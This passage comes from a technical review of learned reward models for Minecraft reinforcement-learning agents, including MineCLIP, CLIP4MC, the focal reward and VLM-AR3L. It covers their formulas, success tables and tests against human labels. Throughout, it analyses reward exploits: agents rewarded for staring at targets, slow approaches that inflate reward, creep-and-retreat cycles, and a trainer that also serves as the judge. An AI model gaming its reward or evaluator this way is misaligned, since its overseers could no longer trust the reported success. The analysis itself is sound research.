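One likely reason is that the raw probability rewards the agent just for staying in the episode. With four prompts, a clip that fits none of them especially well still gets a probability of around 0.25. Over 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent wandering around an empty field would collect about 21.7 points, compared with zero under DIRECT.

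If completing the task ends the episode, the agent also gives up this reward by succeeding. In the invented sheep example, DIRECT needed a success bonus of about 10 points for prompt shearing to earn more than 200 steps of staring. With the raw probability, staring earns 34.6 points and shearing 10.5, so the bonus would have to be about 31. DELTA removes the reward for staring but did no better, probably because moving animals make its signal noisy.

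MineCLIP's success on the cow tasks therefore depends on its formula as much as on its training data. Fan and colleagues chose the formula partly by how well it worked on these tasks, so the main results may be somewhat better than a new user would get on a new task without trying several formulas.

### Unfamiliar terrain, weather and light

Fan and colleagues tested the agents, with no further training, on four tasks in terrain, weather and lighting they had not seen before. The success rate for milking a cow was almost unchanged, at 64.8%. Success rates for the other three tasks fell, from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting a cow, from 80.5% to 62.1% for fighting a spider, and from 47.3% to 39.9% for fighting a zombie.

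Fan and colleagues compared the MineCLIP agents with agents that used the original CLIP's image encoder. In the new conditions, the CLIP agents lost between 32% and 77% of their success rate, and their relative loss was greater than that of the MineCLIP agents on every task. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the YouTube footage on which they trained MineCLIP's encoder.

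The explanation is plausible, but the comparison agents learned by imitation, while the MineCLIP agents learned from a reward. Agents that imitate recorded play often do badly once they drift into situations the recordings don't cover, so the training method could account for some of the gap. Agents trained on CLIP's own reward would have been a closer comparison, but they never succeeded at these tasks.

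The test also measures the policy's visual perception more than the reward, which is not used after training. The agents had the same goals and equipment as in training, and the test left out both sheep tasks. It gives some evidence that an agent can hunt a cow in an unfamiliar landscape, but it does not show that learning to hunt cows helps the agent gather anything else.

### When the trainer is also the judge

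On the creative tasks, the attention version of MineCLIP was used both to train the agents and to measure their success. By this measure, they succeeded 91.6% of the time at digging a hole, 97.6% at laying carpet, 37.4% at finding a nether portal, and 33.4% at finding an ocean. The spread in the ocean results would fit one agent that almost always succeeded and two that almost never did.

Fan and colleagues averaged MineCLIP's scores over each episode and counted the episode as a success if the average was above a threshold. They set the threshold by grouping the scores of 200 sample episodes into two clusters and taking the midpoint between the clusters' centres.

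Training pushes the agent towards whatever MineCLIP scores highly. If MineCLIP overrates some behaviour, the agent will tend to learn it, and the same error will then make that behaviour count as a success in the evaluation. The portal task, for example, requires the agent to approach a portal and go through it, but an agent that kept the portal in view without entering might still get a high average score.

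Fan and colleagues report that MineCLIP's assessments agreed closely with human labels on the sample episodes for all four tasks. This is useful evidence, but a model can assess a fixed set of episodes accurately and still make mistakes on the unusual behaviour that an agent finds by searching for high scores. The most direct check would be to have people score the test episodes that produced the published success rates.

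One result suggests that the evaluation didn't simply favour agents trained on the same version of MineCLIP that scored them. The attention version scored all the agents, but those trained on the averaging version did better on three of the four tasks. On the portal task, they scored 89.8%, compared with 37.4% for those trained on the attention version. However, the two versions learned from the same footage and started from the same CLIP weights, so they may well share many of their errors.

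Jiang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained an agent to dig holes with their own reward model, CLIP4MC. As they had expected, this agent's average MineCLIP score was lower than that of an agent trained on MineCLIP's reward. The scores don't show whether the CLIP4MC agent was worse at digging or only worse at getting high MineCLIP scores. Jiang and colleagues also couldn't compute a success rate to compare with the original 91.6% because Fan and colleagues had not published the thresholds, so they reported success rates over a range of possible thresholds.

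The only other reward in the creative comparison was the original CLIP. Agents trained with it scored 26.3% on the portal, 9.9% on the ocean, and zero on the other two tasks. MineCLIP clearly moved the agents' behaviour further toward what it was designed to reward. Digging and carpet-laying are simple enough that high scores probably reflect real success much of the time. But the percentages are less reliable than those for the programmatic tasks, where the game confirmed the result.

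### What the agents did not have to gather

Fan and colleagues gave their agents any equipment a task required. For milking, the agent started with an empty bucket, which takes three iron ingots to make, according to Minecraft's *Taking Inventory Bucket*. For shearing, it started with shears, which take two (Beebom's *How to Make Shears in Minecraft*). A player starting from nothing would have to work up to iron before milking a cow.

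The hunting agents began with a diamond sword. Agents fighting monsters also had a shield and a full set of diamond armour, which takes 24 diamonds to make, according to Sportskeeda's *How to Make an Armor in Minecraft*. For the creative tasks, the agents received an iron shovel for digging and a supply of carpets to lay.

MineDojo's full set of actions lets an agent craft, equip, place, drop and destroy items, but Fan and colleagues removed these actions because their twelve tasks didn't require them. Their agents could only turn the camera, make six movements, "use" and "attack". The agents saw the picture on the screen, their position and direction, and the blocks immediately around them, but not their inventory. They always started with the right tool, so they never had to work out which one they needed.

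These choices made the experiments manageable, but they also removed most of what makes gathering difficult in Minecraft. The animals appeared near the agent, so the search was short. Hunting counted as successful once the animal was dead, whether or not the agent picked up the meat. Only milking and shearing required the agent to obtain a resource, and it did not have to use either resource afterwards. MineDojo's website describes the method as "far from solving the game".

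An agent could still have reused parts of a routine, since all four animal tasks begin with finding the right animal and walking up to it. The results don't show whether it did, because none of the five conditions let Fan and colleagues compare each four-task agent with agents trained on one task at a time. They also trained a single agent on all twelve tasks, but those tasks had the same short goals and ready-made tools.

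## Training experiments with later reward models

An agent can collect MineCLIP's reward just by looking at the target, and the reward doesn't rise reliably as the agent gets closer. Since 2022, researchers have tried giving the reward less often, training the model on better data, measuring the target's size on the screen, and using a general-purpose model to compare images. Most of them tested their rewards on cows, sheep and spiders, as Fan and colleagues had.

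### Rewarding only a new best score

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu et al., 2023) makes the smallest change and leaves MineCLIP itself unmodified. It introduces DECKARD, an agent that collects and crafts items along the tech tree. Codex, a language model, first predicts which ingredients and tools each item needs. DECKARD then trains a separate policy for each material it has to collect, starting from VPT, a network already trained to play by imitating human players. During training, the agent starts with the items from the previous stage, so the policy that learns to mine cobblestone begins with a wooden pickaxe.

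To compute the reward, DECKARD averages MineCLIP's scores over the last 50 steps. If c(t) is that average,

r(t) = 0.005 × max(c(t) − 21, 0)

The agent receives r(t) only when the score is higher than at any earlier point in the episode. It also receives 1 point when the target item enters its inventory.

This removes most of the gain from staring. As the agent finds a tree and walks up to it, the score climbs and each new maximum earns a reward. Once the score levels off, standing there earns more only when a random fluctuation produces a new maximum, which happens less and less often as the record gets higher. If the score fluctuated independently from step to step, an agent that stared for a whole episode of 1,000 steps could expect only seven or eight new maxima.

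MineDojo's hand-written cow reward works similarly, but uses the shortest distance so far instead of the highest score. DECKARD's rule also avoids a problem with DELTA, because it doesn't penalize the agent when the score falls. An agent that chops a log and then turns away from the tree keeps the reward it has earned.

The rule has its own weakness, though, because an agent could earn more by approaching slowly. The hand-written reward gives points only for the distance gained, whereas DECKARD rewards each new maximum for its whole excess over 21. If the average rises steadily from 21 to 25 over 50 steps, the agent earns a total of 0.51 before discounting. If the same rise takes 200 steps, the agent earns 2.01, twice the reward for the item itself.

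Nottingham and colleagues did not compare this rule with MineCLIP's ordinary reward, so their results show only that agents can learn to gather materials using the rule. DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe after 2.6 million training steps. Without Codex's predictions it needed 32 million, because it trained policies for about fifteen materials, most of which aren't needed for a stone pickaxe.

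Agents trained with the same reward but without dividing the task into stages matched DECKARD at collecting logs and sand, which take only one stage. They failed completely at items further up the tech tree. The MineCLIP reward could guide an agent to a nearby material, but progressing from logs to a stone pickaxe required a plan.

### Making the score rise on approach

Jiang and colleagues kept MineCLIP's architecture but trained their model, CLIP4MC, on cleaner data and some deliberately wrong labels.

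To clean the data, the researchers transcribed the YouTube audio again with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and used another model to add punctuation. They then cut a 16-second clip around the middle of each passage that named something in the game. Since a clip might jump from chopping a tree to sorting an inventory, they divided it into three segments and kept the one that best matched the transcript. This gave 1.28 million video-text pairs. They kept half, preferring those in which the thing named in the transcript looked large on the screen.

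MineCLIP chose the best segment of each clip and provided the size estimates. To find a cow in a frame, Jiang and colleagues used it to compare each small patch of the image with the word "cow" and with the names of other things in the game. They then drew a box around the largest connected group of patches that matched "cow". This method needs no human labels, but objects that MineCLIP recognises poorly are less likely to be included in the cleaned data.

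The deliberate errors use the same boxes. A cow looks larger as the agent approaches, so Jiang and colleagues treated its size as a rough measure of progress. They first tried giving less weight to pairs with a small target. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate correct matches from incorrect ones. They then swapped some of the correct clips for random clips from the same batch, with probability

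P = 0.5 × max(1 − A / (0.02 × S), 0)

where A is the area of the box and S the area of the whole frame. If the target covers 1% of the frame, the probability of a swap is 25%. If it covers 2% or more, the probability is zero.

With a 25% chance of a swap, the model can minimise its loss by giving the correct clip a probability of about 75% instead of nearly 100%. Clips of distant cows therefore get lower scores than clips of nearby ones. The 50% limit keeps the swaps from destroying the model's general ability to match clips with text.

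A square covering 2% of a 160 × 256 pixel frame is about 29 pixels wide, so the swaps affect the score only while the target looks small. Once the agent is close, they do not train the model to score hitting a cow above standing beside it. Jiang and colleagues also expected no benefit on a creative task such as digging a hole, because there is no hole to measure until the agent digs one.

Each of eight tasks had its own agent, trained with four random seeds for a million steps per run. The reward was MineCLIP's DIRECT formula multiplied by 0.1, plus 100 points for success. The table gives success rates in percent with standard errors. The middle column gives results for MineCLIP's architecture trained on the cleaned data without swaps.

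| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, cleaned data | Official MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Fight a spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
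| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The choice of reward model made almost no difference to milking and shearing, which both end with a single click on an animal that stays nearby. It mattered far more for hunting, where the agent has to chase the animal.

Much of CLIP4MC's gain came from more consistent results across training runs. For hunting a cow, official MineCLIP's mean of 11.6% and its standard error are consistent with one agent succeeding about 45% of the time and three almost never succeeding. CLIP4MC's small standard error means that all four of its agents learned the task to a similar level. With only four runs each, a t-test between CLIP4MC and official MineCLIP gives a p-value of about 0.005 for chickens, 0.04 for pigs, 0.08 for cows and 0.4 for sheep. The advantage is clear for chickens, where an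 agent trained on official MineCLIP tended to look at the sky, but the difference for sheep could easily be chance.

The comparison also slightly favoured the new models. Jiang and colleagues trained each of them for 20 passes through the data and chose the version that produced the best agents, while official MineCLIP came as a single fixed model.

The cleaning seems to have helped less than the swaps. In a separate cow-hunting test, agents succeeded 17.3% of the time with the model trained on cleaned data and 4.0% with one trained on a random sample of MineDojo's clips, but the first figure has a standard error of 10.6.

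In these experiments, staring at an animal could not have been the best strategy. With a weight of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, MineCLIP's reward adds up to less than 10 points over a 500-step episode, while a kill at the 25th step is worth 79 points after discounting. Agents that failed to hunt had probably made too few kills to learn from. A reward that leads the agent to the animal more often makes a first kill more likely, which would explain why CLIP4MC helped most with hunting.

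### Measuring the target's size and position

The patch method behind CLIP4MC's size estimates can also supply the reward directly. In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) used GPT-4 to name the object the agent must aim at, such as a sheep when the task is to harvest wool. A modified MineCLIP then marked the patches of the current frame where that object appeared, instead of comparing a whole clip with a whole sentence.

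Their focal reward is the average over all patches of m × k. Here m is 1 if the patch shows the target and 0 if it doesn't, and k is a weight that falls off from the centre of the view:

k(i, j) = exp( −(i − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² − (j − μ₂)² / 2σ₂² )

The patch is in row i and column j, the centre is at (μ₁, μ₂), and σ₁ and σ₂ are a third of the view's height and width. A patch in the corner counts about 15% as much as one in the middle. The reward therefore rises when the agent approaches the target or turns to face it.

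The weighting matters because a player can act only on what is under the crosshair in the centre of the screen. It also discourages the agent from standing back to keep several animals in view. When Jiang and Lu placed two of each animal nearby, the agent successfully hunted a cow 67.0% of the time with the weighting and 14.5% without it.

In their main experiments, each agent trained on one hunting task for a million steps, again with four seeds and 100 points for success. With the focal reward, agents succeeded 71.3% of the time when hunting cows, 68.8% for sheep, 58.3% for pigs and 29.5% for chickens. Agents trained with MineCLIP's reward succeeded at most 5.3% of the time on any of these tasks, and those trained with only the success reward at most 2.5%. The focal reward also led to better results at milking and shearing.

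The agent still receives the focal reward at every step, so if the reward's weight is too high, staring at an animal can still earn more than killing it. With the weight of 5 that Jiang and Lu used, a cow that fills a tenth of the view, right in the centre, earns the agent about 0.46 points per step, or 40 points over a 200-step episode after discounting. A kill at the 25th step earns more, at 79 points. At a weight of 50, the same stare would earn 400 points, which may be why agents did worse when Jiang and Lu tried that weight.

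The focal reward also does not depend on the verb. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" give the same reward for every frame, so the agent can learn what to do once it reaches the cow only from the success signal. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that they gave up some of MineCLIP's theoretical generality for better performance on tasks with a visible target.

In the tree-chopping task, the agent started in a forest with a golden axe. Three of the four runs learned the task with the focal reward, and the same number did with MineCLIP's reward. Breaking a log takes about six attack actions in a row, which an untrained policy rarely produces. Jiang and Lu think this is the main difficulty and suggest that self-imitation might help. A reward that guides the agent well toward a tree may therefore do little to help it collect logs, the first material in the tech tree, which it needs for everything that follows.

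### Learning from comparisons between images

General-purpose vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini, can answer questions about images. They are too slow to score every step of training, but they can produce labels for training a smaller network. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced a method that does this with pairs of images collected from the agent's play during training. The method first prompts the large model to describe both images and compare how well each achieves the goal. It then prompts the model to turn that analysis into a preference label, a judgement of which image is closer to completing the task. A small reward network learns from these labels, and the policy learns from the network's scores.

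The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings. If r(i) and r(j) are the network's scores for two images, the probability that image i is the better one is

P(i better than j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the large model's labels as probable as possible.

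Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. Adding 5 points to every image's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. That level matters because a high reward at every step can again make it worthwhile for the agent to delay success.

*VLM-AR3L* builds on this method. It reports that absolute rewards, which score a single image, drift during training. Its reward network gave substantially different scores to the same expert recording after 512,000 steps and after 942,000. VLM-AR3L therefore adds a relative reward from a second network, which compares two images and estimates the probability that one is closer to the goal.

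At each step, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. Let p₊ be its probability that the current image is better. It then sees the images in the opposite order and gives p₋, the probability that the earlier one is better. The relative reward is

- +1 if p₊ > 0.52 and p₋ < 0.48
- −1 if p₋ > 0.52 and p₊ < 0.48
- 0 in all other cases

The policy's total reward is the average of the absolute and relative rewards, after both are scaled the same way. A threshold of 0.52 requires very little confidence, so the rule mainly checks that the network gives the same answer in both orders. Agents did noticeably worse without this check.

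An agent that stares at a sheep should get a relative reward of zero, because the two images look alike, and one that walks away should get −1. But the relative reward depends only on the direction of a change, so an agent can exploit it. For example, an agent could creep towards a sheep for 40 steps, run back to where it started in 10, and repeat. If the network estimates distance perfectly, the agent gets +1 on 31 of every 50 steps and −1 on the other 19, a net gain of 12 points per cycle without ever touching the sheep.

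A simpler way to reward progress is to subtract the earlier absolute score from the current one. *VLM-AR3L* tested this and found that it worked less well than training a separate comparison network. Jiang and Lu likewise got poor results when they rewarded changes in the focal reward, and DELTA did badly on Fan and colleagues' animal tasks. Subtraction probably works poorly because nearby frames differ only slightly in real progress and each score has its own error, so the difference between two scores is mostly noise.

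### Results without a success reward

VLM-AR3L's agents learned only from images and the written goal. They received no reward from the game for success, which makes this a harder test than those in MineDojo and CLIP4MC. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the preference labels. Each agent learned one task, always in the same generated world, with the animal or monster nearby and the right tool in its hand. The table gives success rates with standard errors across three seeds.

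| Reward | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow | Fight a spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| RL-VLM-F | 0.50 ± 0.32 | 0.47 ± 0.38 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.53 ± 0.36 |
| MineCLIP | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.11 ± 0.09 |
| Original CLIP | 0.37 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.16 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.58 ± 0.33 | 0.99 ± 0.04 |
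| Success reward only | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.13 | 0.84 ± 0.10 |

VLM-AR3L did far better than MineCLIP on all four tasks. MineCLIP may have given no useful guidance on milking, since agents trained with it reached 0.31, while agents with the original CLIP or only a success reward reached 0.37.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. *VLM-AR3L* describes testing the best checkpoint from each of three runs on five episodes, which makes 15 episodes per task. An agent with a true success rate of 52% could easily succeed in anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of so few episodes, and picking the best checkpoint favours lucky results. The published averages must include more episodes than the description implies, because a run tested on five episodes can only score a multiple of 0.2, so three runs cannot all score 0.95.

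VLM-AR3L beat the hand-written reward at milking a cow by 0.95 to 0.38, but the hand-written reward might have done better with the weights Fan and colleagues used. It gave 0.1 points per block of approach and 10 points for the milk. Fan and colleagues gave 10 and 200, so their reward weighted approaching the cow five times as heavily relative to success.

VLM-AR3L's results also depend on which model supplies the labels. With Phi-3.5, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, agents still succeeded 81% of the time at milking but only 37% at hunting a cow. With another small model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, the rates were 43% for milking and 19% for hunting.

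In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the policy directly on preference labels. They argue against using a reward network because its errors carry over into everything the policy learns. Using recorded data, their method succeeded 70.0% of the time on average across four simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F and 51.9% for copying the recordings. Their experiments did not include Minecraft, where an agent has to find its target before it can act on it.

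### Rewards written as code

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward as a Python function instead of using a network that looks at images. The function reads data from the game, including the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, and the agent's health and position. GPT-4 checks the code for errors using a second prompt. After a round of training, it uses a third prompt to examine the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes and suggest improvements.

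A person could read the reward code and correct its errors. In the search for diamonds, the first version rewarded movement, so the agent moved back and forth. A later version penalised lava in view, so the agent looked up or down, which kept it from exploring. The next revision limited the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn aside and continue.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with MineCLIP's reward, starting both from a policy already trained by imitation. In open plains where trees are rare, the starting policy reached a tree in 2.5% of episodes. Training with MineCLIP's reward raised this to 65.6%, and training with the generated code raised it to 73.4%. For reaching a cow, the figures were 22.4%, 44.9% and 56.3%. Success at finding diamond ore rose only from 38.9% to 40.5% with MineCLIP, compared with 45.2% with the code. Li and colleagues attribute MineCLIP's small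 gain there to underground scenes looking too similar for it to tell apart.

These tasks ended when the agent came within a short distance of its target. The results show that MineCLIP can help an agent that already knows how to walk and look around approach a tree, but the tasks did not test whether it can help the agent chop the tree. With code rewards for logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds, agents that started in the plains obtained a diamond 28.1% of the time, while the imitation policy never did.

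### Why MineCLIP's results differ between experiments

Several of these experiments used the attention version of MineCLIP on the same tasks but got very different results. The table shows success rates in percent. Each column is labeled with the model or reward that the experiment introduced.

| | MineDojo | CLIP4MC | Focal reward | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | – | 31 |
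| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | – | 20 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 28.5 | 5.3 | – |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | – | 11 |
| Self-imitation | yes | no | no | no |
| Success reward | yes, size unclear | 100 points | 100 points | none |
| Tasks per agent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is widest for hunting a cow, most likely because none of the later experiments used self-imitation, which let Fan and colleagues' agents copy a rare kill many times. Jiang and colleagues left it out because their agents already performed well on other tasks without it.

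Self-imitation can't explain the shearing result, which was far better with MineCLIP in CLIP4MC's experiment than in the original. Each of CLIP4MC's agents learned a single task and could use all one million steps for it, while Fan and colleagues' agents had to learn from the prompt whether to shear a sheep or hunt it. The 100 points for success also outweighed anything an agent could earn by staring, which may not have been true of the original success reward.

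VLM-AR3L's low figures for MineCLIP probably come from a weaker form of the reward as well as from the missing success signal. Its agents received MineCLIP's raw similarity score, with no negative prompts and no correction for chance. DECKARD subtracts 21 from that score before using it, which suggests that even unremarkable clips score around 20. The score therefore has the same flaw as the raw probability that failed on Fan and colleagues' animal tasks, because agents earn most of the reward just by staying in the episode. The effect is clearest in VLM-AR3L's spider fights, where agents trained with only the success reward succeeded 84% of the time and agents trained with only MineCLIP's score succeeded 11% of the time.

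VLM-AR3L also used short MineCLIP prompts such as "hunt a cow", while Jiang and colleagues used "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". MineCLIP was trained on transcript passages of at least 16 tokens, so the longer prompt is closer to its training data.

Even two experiments from the same laboratory, using the same released model and the same number of training steps, gave different results. Agents succeeded at hunting a sheep 28.5% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' experiment and 5.3% of the time in Jiang and Lu's. Jiang and Lu gave MineCLIP's reward ten times the weight and cut episodes from 500 steps to 200, which left less time for a chase. Chance may also explain much of the difference, since the mean of 28.5% and its standard error are consistent with two agents succeeding more than half the time and two never succeeding.

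These differences make published success rates an unreliable way to rank the newer rewards. Agents hunting a cow succeeded 71.3% of the time with the focal reward, 52% with VLM-AR3L and 39.8% with CLIP4MC, but VLM-AR3L's agents had no success reward, while the others received 100 points for each kill. *VLM-AR3L* left CLIP4MC out of its comparison because Jiang and colleagues had not released the trained model.

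## Tests of the reward models against human labels and game state

The result of a training run depends not only on the reward model but also on the learning algorithm, the success reward and a good deal of luck. Researchers can test the reward model more directly by running it on labelled clips or images and counting its mistakes. MineCLIP made almost no mistakes on one such test and did no better than chance on another.

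### Telling successes from failures

For each of their four creative tasks, Fan and colleagues had people pick out 100 successful and 100 failed episodes, then used these episodes to set MineCLIP's threshold for success.

The clustering method, k-means, doesn't use the human labels. It starts with two centres, assigns each episode's average score to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned scores, and repeats until nothing changes. If successes score around 0.6 and failures around 0.2, the threshold halfway between the centres ends up near 0.4. This works well when the sample has plenty of both, but if nearly every episode had failed, the method would still split them into two groups and count the higher-scoring group as successes.

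Fan and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes that MineCLIP labels correctly, FP the number of failures it labels as successes, and FN the number of successes it labels as failures. A perfect judge has an F1 score of 100%. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that labels every episode a success scores 67%, so a useful judge must score higher than that.

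They also tried five harder tasks, using 50 YouTube clips of each and a set of negative clips. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with the harder tasks in the last five rows.

| Task | MineCLIP (attention) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
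| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

On the four simple tasks, the attention version's lowest score corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 episodes. Its score for building a house is much worse. Fan and colleagues don't give the size of the negative set, but if it also had 50 clips, labeling every clip as a house would have scored higher than MineCLIP did.

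The difference could arise because houses vary far more than minecarts do, and 16 frames may show only a wall or a floor. An automatic judge would be most useful for building, because many of the creative tasks ask for a structure. The tests on the harder tasks also used human footage, so they don't measure how well MineCLIP would judge an agent's clumsier attempts at building.

### Ranking two moments

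*VLM-AR3L* tested whether models can tell which of two images is closer to completing a task. Each of its four Minecraft tasks had 100 pairs of images. The second image showed progress over the first in half of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP (attention) | 45 | 56 | 55 | 39 |
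| Original CLIP | 50 | 62 | 64 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 64 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-3.5 | 63 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 78 | 80 | 76 |

MineCLIP got 195 of the 400 pairs right, or 49%, compared with 79% for Gemini. Its 39% on hunting a cow could be due to chance, since random guessing on all four tasks would give at least one score that far from 50% about 13% of the time.

Gemini's accuracy on the spider pairs depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 82% when the prompt simply asked for a label, but only 62% when the prompt first asked for a description and comparison of both images.

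*VLM-AR3L* calls the labels "pseudo" ground truth, and the pairs without progress include some in which the two images are equally close to the goal. Gemini could answer that there was no difference, which counted as correct for those pairs. A model that only produces similarity scores will almost never give two images the same score, so it would get about half of those pairs wrong. If all 50 pairs without progress were ties, even a model that ranked every other pair correctly would score only about 75%. Ties could therefore explain part of the gap between MineCLIP and Gemini, but not a score at chance level.

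### Why both results can hold

The two tests used different tasks, and the first was easier. A failed search for an ocean may never show any water, so a model could separate it from a successful search just by recognising water. In the second test, two moments from a cow hunt are likely to show the same cow, grass and sword, so they are harder to tell apart.

Averaging over an episode also removes much of the noise in MineCLIP's scores. Suppose successful episodes score 0.7 on average and failed ones 0.5, and each individual score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging 25 independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, so a threshold of 0.6 would classify more than 99% of episodes correctly. But if two moments in the same episode had true scores only 0.02 apart, the model would rank them correctly about 53% of the time with the same noise in each score. These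 invented numbers show how one model could get both results.

During training the agent gets a reward at every step, so the policy has to learn from noisy individual scores. These can be averaged over many episodes, but that takes a lot of play.

The format of the second test also put MineCLIP at a disadvantage. MineCLIP takes 16 frames of video, and *VLM-AR3L* doesn't explain how it used MineCLIP to score single images. If the test repeated one image 16 times, the clip would contain no movement. The original CLIP, which takes single images, did better than MineCLIP on all four tasks even though it wasn't trained on Minecraft. A fairer test of MineCLIP would compare pairs of short clips.

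### Size and distance

A useful reward should rise as the agent gets closer to its target. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,000 steps of cow hunting and measured the Pearson correlation between each model's reward and the largest size of the cow in the last 16 frames. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.62 for official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the same architecture trained on cleaned data, and 0.81 for CLIP4MC.

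Jiang and colleagues estimated the cow's size with a modified MineCLIP rather than taking it from the game, and CLIP4MC had learned from size estimates made in the same way. They also transformed the sizes to spread out the small values, where CLIP4MC's training makes a difference. The result confirms that CLIP4MC learned what its training was meant to teach, but it is weaker evidence of how well the reward tracks real progress.

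Jiang and Lu used the simulator to get the true distance. They ran agents they had already trained, sampled 10,000 steps for each of four animals, and calculated Spearman correlations between reward and distance, which compare only the order of the values. A good reward rises as the distance falls, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Reward | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal reward | −0.704 | −0.701 | −0.761 | −0.835 |
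| MineCLIP | −0.374 | −0.585 | −0.460 | −0.544 |

The focal reward, which measures how large and central the target looks, tracks distance better than MineCLIP's reward for every animal. Jiang and Lu describe MineCLIP's reward as uncorrelated with distance and illustrate this with three frames from a milking episode, but their table shows a moderate correlation.

Both sets of figures reflect visibility as well as distance, because Jiang and Lu set the distance to infinity whenever the target animal was out of sight. The correlation therefore depends partly on whether the reward drops when the animal leaves the view. For example, if the animal were visible on 80% of steps, a reward of 1 for seeing it and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of about −0.70 with distance, even though it contains no information about how far away a visible animal is. Correlations for the visible steps alone would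 separate the two effects.

MineCLIP seems to recognise objects well. Jiang and Lu tested their modified version on 14 screenshots from a Google image search, and it found 22 of the 24 animals, trees and flowers in them. Grounded SAM, a general-purpose object detector, found 14 of the 24. Poor object recognition therefore probably doesn't explain MineCLIP's trouble ranking moments in a hunt.

### Better test scores, worse rewards

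MineCLIP learns to match clips with transcripts, so Jiang and colleagues measured its quality by testing it on 4,096 pairs they had set aside. For each clip, a model ranked all 4,096 transcripts, and the researchers counted how often the right one came first or in the top ten. They compared three models with the same architecture but different training data. The table gives percentages, with standard errors for the success rates of agents trained on each model's reward.

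| Training data | Right transcript first | In top ten | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that match their transcripts | 12.7 | 37.9 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 12.1 ± 12.0 |
| Same, preferring large targets | 12.4 | 35.3 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 |
| Random sample | 11.1 | 32.4 | 81.7 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.6 |

The model in the first row was best at matching videos with text, but agents trained on the second model's reward did better at milking and hunting. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning to match videos with text doesn't fully meet the requirements of reinforcement learning.

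This comparison is weak evidence for the idea, though the idea makes sense because a model can often match a clip just by recognising the subject. The difference in hunting is much smaller than its standard errors, the difference in milking is borderline, and the order reverses for shearing. Jiang and colleagues also chose the best version of each model for matching separately from the version they used to train agents, so the two halves of a row may describe different networks.

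The original CLIP scored 80.6% at recognising whether an episode showed a successful attempt to dig a hole, compared with 67% for always answering yes. Yet agents trained on its reward never dug one successfully, at least as judged by MineCLIP. A model can recognise a finished hole without producing a reward that helps an agent before the hole exists.

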